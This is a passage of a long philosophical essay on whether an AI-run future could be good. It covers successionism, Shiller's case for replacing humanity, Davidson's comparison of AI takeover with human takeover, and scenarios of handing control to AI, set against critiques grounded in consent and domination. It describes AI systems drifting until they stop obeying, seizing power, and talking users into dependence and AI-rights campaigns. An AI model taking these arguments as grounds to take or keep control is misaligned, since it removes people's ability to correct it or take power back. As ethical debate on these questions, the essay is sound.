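so the tiny deliberate share produces about ten times as much as everything else. If Greenblatt is right, it matters less whether AI workers feel satisfied than whether anyone in charge wants good lives to exist.

Barnett replied that an AI that gave itself an intensely happy experience for selfish reasons would create as much value as one that gave the same experience to somebody else. Greenblatt agreed that selfish happiness counts but expected far less of it, since selfish beings have little reason to create huge numbers of others. He also expected current training methods to produce AI that cares about outcomes in the world rather than its own experiences. Barnett could reply that a vast population of poorer AI systems might produce more well-being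 than a few billion very rich humans.

Greenblatt's preference for human control therefore depends on what people would do with it. He expects thoughtful people who reflect at length to come closer to his own broadly utilitarian views than AI systems would. It is unclear how anyone could check this. AI systems might reflect too. In the guest essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) favours systems whose values change as they reflect.

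Another commenter, Rohin Shah, offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and that humanity holds a random thousand of them, including Shah's. If people stay in control, his values get one thousandth of the total weight. Now let an AI hold S sets, also drawn at random from the million. The chance that his are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is

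(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

however many sets the AI holds. Anyone whose values exist among humans today does a thousand times worse by drawing again.

The model shows why people with unusual moral views might want to keep humanity's existing values. But it assumes that the AI's values are a fresh draw, which Barnett disputes. If there were an even chance that training on human writing passed on humanity's thousand sets of values intact, Shah's values would have an expected weight of about 1 in 2,000, and he would lose half of what he had instead of 99.9%.

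Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so a utilitarian can't assume that people will still believe in it 500 years from now. Shah admitted to some worry, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI because those humans would share more of his background.

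One commenter who mostly sided with Barnett worried that if AI systems are conscious, most of their experience will probably come from working, not from enjoying what they make. They might not need physical pain, but fear and stress could be useful even to very intelligent workers, so an AI economy could produce misery as a by-product. Factory farming suggests that human control might not prevent this.

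### The same forecast, judged twice

Barnett sounded more worried in a 2023 comment about how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. AI and robots would go from producing about 10% of economic output to nearly all of it in one to ten years. People would retire and keep their official titles while AI held the real power. The systems would serve people at first, but their values would drift until they decided to stop obeying, and humanity would end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this outcome somewhat likely and "very bad", but he had some hope because people could use AI to see it coming.

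About two years later, after Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, critics brought the comment up again. He answered that the scenario was still his best guess about how things could go wrong, but that he had worded it poorly and should have distinguished violent disempowerment from a peaceful transfer of power through law and trade. He considers the first wrong, but now thinks the second would probably be good or at least neutral. He said his views had changed, though less than the critics supposed. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also expects unaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights instead of overthrowing governments.

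The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the 2023 story very well. In that story, people give up power to systems that serve them, and the systems later stop serving them. Even if this happens without violence, people didn't agree to it. The change from "very bad" to "good" also shows that one person could judge roughly the same forecast very differently. Much of the disagreement about AI-run futures may likewise be about how good an outcome would be, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

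### Would people do much better?

Even if AI would waste most of the future, people might too. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, considers this possibility in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series. He distinguishes surviving from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best one it could achieve. The expected loss from failing to survive is then 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. The expected loss from failing to flourish is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

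MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure for flourishing in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays. They argue that a future could seem wonderful to the people in it, with abundance, freedom and very little suffering, and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake. Its citizens might own digital minds that suffer out of sight, for instance, or they might be wrong about what makes a life go well. Several smaller mistakes could have the same effect if they multiply. A civilisation that did 60% as well as possible in each of five respects would achieve only

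0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

or 8% of the best result.

This is close to Yudkowsky's fragility argument, applied to people. It is strongest for people who think that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, because on that view a civilisation that leaves most galaxies empty loses nearly all the value it could have had. Someone who thinks that a few billion excellent lives are nearly as good as a future can get, and who sees no great hidden wrong elsewhere, should rate human-led progress much higher.

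Expecting little from a future run by humans is also no reason to expect more from one run by AI. If people would achieve 8% of the value that is possible and AI would achieve 1%, human control would still be eight times as valuable. Showing that AI might do better requires comparing the two directly.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he labels a rough research note, Tom Davidson compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever people could get away with them, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful and honest. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than any parent can watch a child's. Davidson found the models of the time kinder and more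 patient than most people.

But an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI, just as a dictator isn't a typical person. Davidson thinks we know less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. This means that AI systems that seize power could have worse values than humans who do, even if AI values are better on average. Suppose that human values, scored from bad to good, follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values follow one with a better average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so will score about −2.4 on average and the AI systems about −3.6.

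Davidson doesn't fully trust this picture. He argues that seizing power may be weaker evidence of a mind's ultimate goals than of its unwillingness to accept correction and obey the law. An AI could be unwilling to do either and still want things that people would recognise as good. People who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and some will be vengeful or sadistic. They are also more likely than a very capable AI to make huge and stupid mistakes, although a dictator who took an AI's advice could avoid those.

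Davidson's case is weakest where it extrapolates from current models to future ones. He himself expects developers to train AI more and more on automated tasks, such as writing software, where the reward depends on success. This could give AI a drive to make constant progress and avoid anything that isn't strictly necessary. Such an AI might fill the universe with something efficient and nearly worthless, as in the pessimistic story. One participant in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

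Davidson gives no reason to prefer AI rule to human-led progress in which power is widely shared, since both of his cases are much worse than that. But a lone dictator commanding obedient machines would also count as human control. A sadist in that position could fill the universe with suffering, whereas indifferent machines with the same power might leave it empty.

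## May people prefer that humans inherit the future?

The doubts about AI lives might be mistaken. Suppose engineers can build AI systems that are conscious, enjoy their lives more than people do and make better discoveries. Suppose also that there is room for only one civilisation, so people must choose between their own descendants and these systems. Someone who wants progress and counts everybody's happiness equally seems to have no reason left to choose the descendants.

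Successionists accept this conclusion. They think AI should, or at least may rightly, inherit the future from humanity, even if humans disappear. Most people find that repellent, but it is hard to say what entitles them to refuse.

### Heirs made of silicon

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would carry on human culture without human genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like elderly parents, quietly fade away. This didn't alarm Moravec, who called such machines "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025).

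Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, also compares AI to children, whom parents guide but eventually let go. Like the effective accelerationists, he thinks nobody can stop the process. He argues that no single authority runs the world, so researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. He also argues that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with most of the resources and power.

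As with the e/acc appeal to physics, a correct forecast wouldn't make the outcome good, and this forecast is less certain than it sounds. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. The comparison with children has a different problem, because humanity also has human children. A couple might happily leave their house to an adopted son, but not if their daughter would then get nothing.

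Dan Faggella, an AI analyst and podcaster, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He doesn't think just any powerful AI would qualify. In a post that Kulveit quotes, he describes a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents". But when people build a house where mice live, they don't usually think the mice should be glad about it. And if being higher is enough to deserve the future, the successor should hand over the future as soon as something higher comes along.

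Elon Musk brought the idea to its largest audience. In August 2014 he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a new version of his old warning. The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took him to mean machines should replace people.

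Musk didn't say in that sentence what happens to the bootloader afterwards. On a real computer it stays on the disk and no longer runs anything, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. His other remarks don't settle the matter. After an earlier interview, Zvi concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk didn't seem very concerned about human survival, as long as the AI systems were conscious and intelligent. In a later podcast, Musk said he wanted both humanity and AI to develop in the future, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), a Romanian news report.

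### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism attracts people, setting aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Many grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and lifelong experience has taught them that new technology usually makes life better. An idea that relieves this tension can spread even if it is false. Successionism relieves it very well because it lets engineers who might destroy humanity see themselves as heroes creating something greater.

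In Kulveit's account, people can put such an ideology together without anyone designing it, using ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty and the language of the struggle against racism. Chatbots may encourage it, since those that claim to be conscious can get more attention and protection from their users. He notes that less drastic ideas relieve the same tension, such as the idea that responsible people should build the technology first.

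None of this bears on whether successionism is true. People can believe something because they couldn't bear the alternative and still be right. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix. One commenter objected that someone could write much the same essay about the fear of AI, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering them. The preference for humans has an unflattering explanation too, since natural selection would probably have made people favour their own kind whether or not this was justified.

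Such explanations affect how much other people's agreement should count as evidence. If AI engineers would find successionism comforting whether or not it were true, its popularity among them is poor evidence for it, though the arguments for successionism still need an answer.

### The argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It goes roughly like this:

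1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. These minds could fall in love, feel joy and appreciate a beautiful theorem.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the things that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
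4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would produce more well-being if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once people can build such creatures, they should bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller claims that replacing humanity would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He doesn't want anyone killed or coerced. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company.

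The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it by starting from most people's belief that it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today. A ruined climate would make later generations worse off, but it is hard to say who exactly would have a complaint. Large policies change where people live and whom they meet, so after a century or two they change who exists. A woman whose life in the hotter world is worth living can't say that a cooler one would have been better for her, because she would never have existed in it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

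Shiller reasons that if ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because it leads to worse lives instead of better ones, whoever lives them. Then there should be an equally good reason to choose excellent lives over ordinary ones. He adds that most big policies will help some future people and harm others, so if the harms counted and the benefits didn't, nearly every such policy would be forbidden.

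But someone can count the benefits and still give them less weight when lives are already good. She might think that each generation owes the next a decent life, and that the reasons to improve lives beyond that are much weaker. She could condemn ruining the climate and support a dam that did more good than harm, while denying that people must give up having children so that superb lives can replace good ones. Shiller's argument works best for someone who wants as much well-being as possible.

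Shiller also answers three objections. Some people think that struggle and failure give human lives depth. He replies that engineers could give artificial creatures exactly as much difficulty as was good for them, including mortality or bad luck in love, and that humans are unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount by accident. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He thinks it will be easier to build new minds than to repair old ones, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. Others value humanity as part of the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, and that if that isn't enough, a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

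Shiller acknowledges that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can take the argument as proof that one of its premises is false. The reader could avoid the conclusion by doubting whether machines can be conscious, but Shiller warns that this doesn't answer the moral question, and better science might remove the doubt.

### What the last people would lose

The fifth premise faces an objection from the work of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he considers a world in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks many people would despair and lose interest in what they were doing, though they would have little reason to if they cared only about themselves and those they know. Someone searching for a cure that may take 80 years needs there to be patients when it arrives. Scheffler concludes that people's lives depend, more than they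 realise, on strangers who will be born after they die.

If he is right, extinction would take a great deal from the last generations. Shiller can answer that they would have artificial successors to work for, but that would help only with some projects. A mathematician could leave her unsolved problems to machines that would love solving them. But the machines wouldn't get cancer, so they would have no use for a cancer researcher's work. Unless they ate bread, they would also have no use for the village bread recipes that a man had spent his life keeping alive.

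Scheffler's argument shows that the sacrifice is larger than Shiller assumes, but not that it is too large. Shiller's principle compares the sacrifice with the benefit, and even several miserable generations might matter little compared with millions of years of artificial happiness. To still reject Shiller's conclusion, people would have to say that morality doesn't demand a sacrifice this large of them, however much good it would do.

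In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. This gives us a reason to want humanity to survive apart from the happiness of future people, and the argument doesn't rely on anyone's distress. Valuing humanity in this way doesn't require wanting as many people as possible, just as someone who values tigers can want them to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible.

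The successors would have humanity's ability to reason, speak and make art, and more of it, so Frick's view rules out replacing humanity only if humanity is also valuable as the particular thing it is. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, defended valuing existing things in this way. He thought people have reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum that burned a good Vermeer to make room for a better one would have done something wrong, even though its collection had improved.

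This is a good reason not to let humanity die out, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion most people want, that humans should inherit the future. Ten thousand people on an island would keep the species in existence, just as a reserve does for tigers. Shiller could allow the island and still give everything else to the machines.

### Is it a bias like racism?

Successionists often say that preferring humans is speciesism, a term the philosopher Peter Singer made famous, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. Singer was writing about animals, and he compared speciesism to racism. If it is wrong to discount a pig's pain because the pig isn't human, it seems just as wrong to discount a machine's joy because the machine is made of silicon.

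Bernard Williams replied to the general charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He thought the universe has no point of view from which anything matters, so people have to judge from a human one. He also thought the comparison with racism fails, because racists usually feel they need a justification beyond race, such as a false theory about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" is by itself an ordinary reason to help someone.

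Williams then imagined wise and kind aliens who come to Earth, study human history and decide that the universe would be better without us. He thought that people may resist even if the aliens have reasoned well, and that the proper question to ask anyone who wants to help the aliens is "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop others from thinking about justice. That is a strong reply. Many slaveholders also treated being white as reason enough for privilege, so feeling that membership of a group is a reason doesn't show that it is one.

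The charge is easier to assess if we separate three things people might mean when they say that humans should inherit the future. They might simply prefer their own kind, as a mother might pay for her son's piano lessons and not a stranger's. They might mean that an AI system's suffering counts for nothing. Or they might mean that nobody may replace humanity without its consent, whichever side would make better use of the world.

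If the machines are conscious, denying them any moral weight would be a bias much like racism, and torturing one for fun would be wrong for the same reason as torturing a person. But people can prefer their own kind without denying others moral weight. A mother who pays for her son's piano lessons doesn't think other children are worthless, and she would be horrified if someone hurt them to get him a better piano. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism, defends a preference for her own kind. Such a preference doesn't depend on proving that humans would rank highest in an impartial comparison.

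But some preferences for one's own group are wrong. A man who wants everyone in his country to be white a century from now may not intend to harm anyone, but his wish is still racist. It insults his fellow citizens and treats skin colour as if it determined how people live. Being human makes a much larger difference to how someone lives. Human lives include childhood, shared meals and ageing, all of which might be absent from a world of machines.

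A closer comparison is with parents who love Welsh, don't want it to die out, and hope their grandchildren will speak it. They needn't think it's a better language than English, or deny that English gives access to far more books. Few people would call their hope a prejudice, but it would be wrong of them to stop the neighbours' children from speaking English.

People who prefer that humans inherit the future face similar limits, which depend on timing. If they decide not to build conscious successors, they wrong no successor, because none exists yet. The decision prevents some happiness, but so does a couple's decision not to have another child. Once conscious AI systems exist, they have lives of their own, and people can't claim the whole future merely because they were here first. Anyone who wants humans to inherit it therefore has a strong reason to act before such systems exist.

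In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. Crawford's humanism couldn't fill that role if it revered humans for explaining the universe, because AI successors would do that better. Kulveit also warns against defences of humanity that depend on AI remaining incapable or on flatly denying that it could matter morally. A humanism like Williams's would hold up better, since people can be loyal to humanity without believing it is the best at anything.

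### Who counts as "us"?

People might not have to choose between themselves and AI if some AI systems could be "us". Andrea Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that this depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists believe that each of us is a living human organism. On their view, an ordinary computer could never be one of us, however clever or kind it was. Other philosophers believe that each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, plans and character carry on. If a computer can have a mind of the right kind, some AI systems might count as us, and we might not be extinct in a world where only they survived.

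An intermediate possibility is that consciousness requires living tissue, but not necessarily human tissue. In that case, only an AI with suitable biological parts could be conscious.

Sauchelli tests animalism with a thought experiment in which people survive an environmental disaster by gradually replacing everything but their brains and nerves with artificial parts. They keep their memories and might later return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to say that humanity had gone extinct, even if the procedure worked perfectly for everyone. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. If so, they can't consistently define humanity by its biology when they discuss AI.

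But having a mind can't be enough to make something one of us, because then a sufficiently clever octopus would be one of us too. A newly built AI wouldn't continue any particular person's memories either. Neither does a newborn baby, but people count her as one of us because of her parents and the life she will share with others. An AI trained on human books and brought up among people would have a little of this too. This is probably the best way to understand Moravec's "mind children", and it makes belonging to humanity a matter of degree. Sauchelli himself doubts that present AI systems qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital machines can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that they could still deserve moral recognition, as some animals do.

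In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the word "successionism" distracts from a related form of replacement. Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley want to turn themselves into a new species, for instance by merging with AI or copying their minds into computers, rather than have independent machines displace humanity. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has talked about merging with machines and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

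The two groups differ over who should inherit the future, but ordinary humans could disappear either way. Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace humanity from those who expect the two to live side by side. Torres argues that this coexistence wouldn't last, because the posthumans would have no use for unmodified humans and would want the resources those humans took up.

Torres is right that the usual definition of a successionist leaves these people out. But Torres also calls many of them "pro-extinctionists", which confuses what they want with what Torres expects to happen. Someone who favours uploading and expects ordinary people to flourish beside the uploads may be naive, but he doesn't favour extinction. According to Torres's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not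 entities to replace them. A sceptic may doubt his sincerity or his forecast, but those criticisms are different from calling him pro-extinction.

### Replacement without consent

Rejecting speciesism doesn't commit anyone to letting machines kill people to make room for happier beings. Singer held that persons aren't replaceable, meaning that creating one person can't make up for killing another. He thought animals without self-awareness were replaceable. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that Singer's defense of this difference relies on an untenable account of preferences. But one can reject that account and still think it is wrong to kill people and replace them with happier ones.

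Shiller's proposal involves no killing, so the objection has to be about who decides. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would mostly require force or trickery. He also thinks people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. That claim is doubtful, because people who never exist can't complain that they weren't consulted.

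Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) describes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. On these views, an extinction that everybody freely chose and nobody suffered from would not be wrong. People who value humanity for its own sake would still regret it, but they could hardly say that anyone had violated their rights.

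It is very unlikely that everybody would choose it, however. Suppose 99% of today's 8.3 billion people decide to have no children and leave everything to the machines. The other 1%, about 83 million people, go on having three children per couple, and so do their descendants. Each generation is then 1.5 times as large as the last, and after twelve generations there are

83 million × 1.5¹² ≈ 10.8 billion

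people, more than there are now. A voluntary extinction would need almost unanimous agreement for centuries, because the people who disagreed would be the ones who had children. Keeping them to a token number would take the kind of force that Shiller rules out. He could still ask people to use less of the world than they might, but he couldn't count on their disappearing.

Consent also has to be real. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights. If a far more persuasive system talked humanity into stepping aside, its success would be little evidence that stepping aside was right.

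A company that built humanity's replacement without asking would wrong people even if the machines were as happy as claimed. A homeowner may refuse to sell her house to a family who would enjoy it more than she does. Her refusal would be harder to defend if the family had nowhere to live and she owned a hundred other houses that stood empty. Likewise, people would have a weaker case for excluding machines that already existed and needed somewhere to live. People also have a much stronger claim to keep the Earth than to keep conscious machines out of galaxies that no human will ever visit.

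## What do people lose if they live well but no longer decide?

In comfortable disempowerment, people keep the Earth, their homes and their children, and the machines that run everything treat them well. *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt, describes a similar bargain between countries. Americans can press a big red button that would make China the first hyperpower, so far ahead that Americans would have only a hazy idea of what its scientists were doing. They would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they would never regain control.

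Many Americans would refuse the bargain, partly out of rivalry with China. Some would probably still refuse if the power went to machines that belonged to no country. They would have to explain what they would lose, since the bargain would leave them healthier and richer.

### Five versions of handover

In 2026 several writers on AI safety argued that people might reasonably choose to give AI control. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a recommended plan written as a story. In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays it until 2040. They forbid sudden leaps in which AI rapidly improves AI, make the largest training centres publish their research, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels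 of AI capability. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing hardware that the other has built under it.

The plan's extra decade is for making AI safe, sharing its benefits and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and his co-authors believe people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. In the plan's story, people spend ten years taking deliberately reversible steps before a handoff to AI in 2040 that may be irreversible.

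Scott Alexander defended the general idea of handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). The same month, he criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker for playing down AI's dangers. Alexander separates handover from successionism, which he defines more harshly than Shiller would, as the view that AI should take over even if it kills people or overrides their interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that well-designed AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander suspects the idea sounds wrong because people see the state as the expression of a nation, whereas he sees it as a service provider. He argues that cities would use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat lawmaking differently.

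He describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. In the first, "Kemalist AI", humans go on governing, but the army consists of machines loyal to democracy itself. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Alexander worries that rulers with AI would no longer need workers and soldiers. A president who commanded the machines could stage a coup whenever he liked, and if three officials had to agree on every order, those three could seize power together. Alexander considers letting voters approve military orders, but he doubts that anyone would set this up.

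Others share his fear. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its owners, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure combines gut estimates with a model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is better evidence that the worry is serious than of how likely the outcome is.

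The name "Kemalist" also suggests a difficulty, which is that an army loyal to democracy has to judge when politicians have betrayed democracy, and voters may disagree. Turkey's generals saw themselves as guardians of the republic Kemal Atatürk founded, and they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

In the second version, "President Claude", an AI runs for president against four human politicians. It can't lie, wants only to serve the public and has better judgement than its rivals. Alexander asks readers to take this as given instead of assuming that the AI has a hidden flaw. White Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 presumably cared more about his abilities than about whether he looked like them, and Alexander asks why it should matter more that a candidate is made of silicon.

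The third version is a "Parliament of Angels". Each citizen trains an AI on their political views, and the AIs negotiate laws as the citizens would if they had thousands of hours to spare. Citizens can overrule their own representative on any issue. The fourth is "Night Watchman", political philosophers' name for a state that does little except protect people from violence and fraud.

In the fifth, "God", people build a godlike AI, conclude that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

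Only some of these would disempower humanity. Voters who can replace President Claude at the next election are still in charge, and so are citizens who can overrule their angels. Under "God", they would have given up control permanently. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection suits the earlier versions much better, because a city can end its contract with a rubbish company.

### Who would have agreed to it?

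*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo's reply to Alexander and the AI Futures Project, begins with her conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He didn't want humanity to end up under a benevolent AI, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he thought it was better than everybody dying. Teslo was struck by how calmly he said this.

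Teslo objects that even the happy version of handover leaves little room for self-determination. She can't see what democracy would mean in it, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also doubts that anyone could ever confirm that the AI in control was benevolent. According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is based on conversations and includes both people who welcome handover and people who are merely resigned to it.

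Alexander can partly answer Teslo on democracy, because he designed his first three versions to protect or improve it. Her objection applies mostly to "God", which she thinks he favours.

Her question about consent is harder to answer, as a dispute later that month showed. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The essay replies that such a process would start by asking people whether to build the technology at all. This is a fair complaint, though democracies have rarely voted on whether to build a technology before it existed.

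A worldwide referendum would meet the complaint, but only for the people who voted. A handover, unlike Shiller's plan for voluntary extinction, would leave billions of people to be born under rulers they didn't choose and couldn't remove. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person shouldn't be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give up every later use of it. A generation that handed over control for good would be giving up its descendants' freedom as well as its own.

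Every child is born under laws that other people made. Nobody alive today voted to ratify the American constitution, yet few Americans regard it as tyranny, partly because they can amend it. Consent therefore matters much more when a decision is permanent.

Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for eight billion people, and he rejects the choice between one AI ruler and extinction. Having so many systems might prevent a sudden seizure of power, but rival AI-run firms could still gradually displace people without anyone planning it.

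The lecture *The Silent Consensus* suggests why so few people describe an alternative. OpenAI published it as its author's own view, and Zvi attributes it to Dean Ball in *AI #195*. Ball thinks the technology industry has plenty of attractive visions of machines, such as flying cars and fusion reactors, but none of institutions. Instead he hears, usually in whispers, that humans will lose their primacy, whether or not people are well looked after.

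### Good treatment that nobody can enforce

The simplest worry about living well without control is that the comfort might end. In joec's short story *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (2026), a teenager wakes up to a polite message on his phone from an AI that has taken over the planet overnight. The AI says that his family is safe and that he can earn good wages if he wants to help. It also says that it can knock anyone unconscious, and that it expects to do so without warning only rarely. He has no reason to think it is lying, but he could do nothing if it changed its mind.

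A comment on rohinmshah's page of short posts offers a more reassuring comparison. The founders of a nonprofit hire people more capable than themselves, retire when they choose, and expect the organisation to continue their work and look after them well. But the founders could sue if the organisation stopped paying their pensions. Humanity would have no independent court to turn to, because whatever took care of it would also run the courts.

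The lack of recourse matters more the longer the arrangement lasts. Suppose that any rulers, human or AI, have a 1% chance per century of turning bad. If people can remove bad rulers and take 20 years on average to do it, they live under bad rule for

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years

in an average century. If they can't remove them, the chance that their rulers are still good after 100 centuries is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

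so bad rule has probably begun, and it won't end unless the rulers improve by themselves.

An advocate of handover would question whether the risk would stay at 1% per century. An AI could keep exact copies of its original values and compare itself with them, which no royal family could do. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%. People might then be safer than they are under human politics, which has its own risk of permanent dictatorship. The argument from security is therefore weak against an AI that is certain to stay good, but nobody knows how to tell whether an AI will, so the argument is strong against any AI that people could build soon.

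### The kindly master

On Philip Pettit's account, people would lose their freedom even if whoever had control always treated them well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he felt like it. Defining freedom as the absence of interference would make the slave free, so Pettit defines it as the absence of domination, by which he means this power to interfere at will.

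He later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and lets her do almost anything except eat macaroons. But the law and customs of the time give him the power to decide what she may do, so her freedom depends on his good mood.

Pettit also argues against the view that the slave with the kind master is free. If being left alone were enough for freedom, a slave could make himself freer by flattering a bad-tempered master into leaving him alone, and it seems wrong to call that a gain in freedom.

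Interference isn't always domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for a drink that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because the friend is following Pettit's own instructions.

The godlike AI seems at first to be a kindly master, because it could forbid even a harmless pleasure tomorrow. Its defenders might answer that it couldn't, because its values would never let it treat people badly. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people would be free under an AI that was certain to leave them alone. Pettit would say that they still depended on its will, however reliable it was.

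The defenders might also compare the AI to the friend with the key, since people asked it to take charge. But Pettit can get his key back the next day, while people couldn't take back control from the AI. The people who gave the AI its instructions would also eventually die, and their grandchildren would live under instructions they never gave and couldn't change.

On Pettit's view, then, "God" is objectionable and the "Parliament of Angels" is acceptable. It is less clear how much the domination would matter. Nora has to flirt and wheedle to get money from Torvald, and a slave watches what he says. An AI that didn't care about flattery would spare people these humiliations, but they would still live well only by its permission. Some people would find that intolerable, while others would soon hardly think about it, especially if the AI had cured their illnesses.

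### Discoveries that somebody else makes

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou describes a feeling he had while reading Alexander on the godlike AI, and again while watching a friend break the world record for the fastest run through the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had Claude work on the run, using software that plans each button press. He had never tried this with the game before, and it took him a couple of days of prompting.

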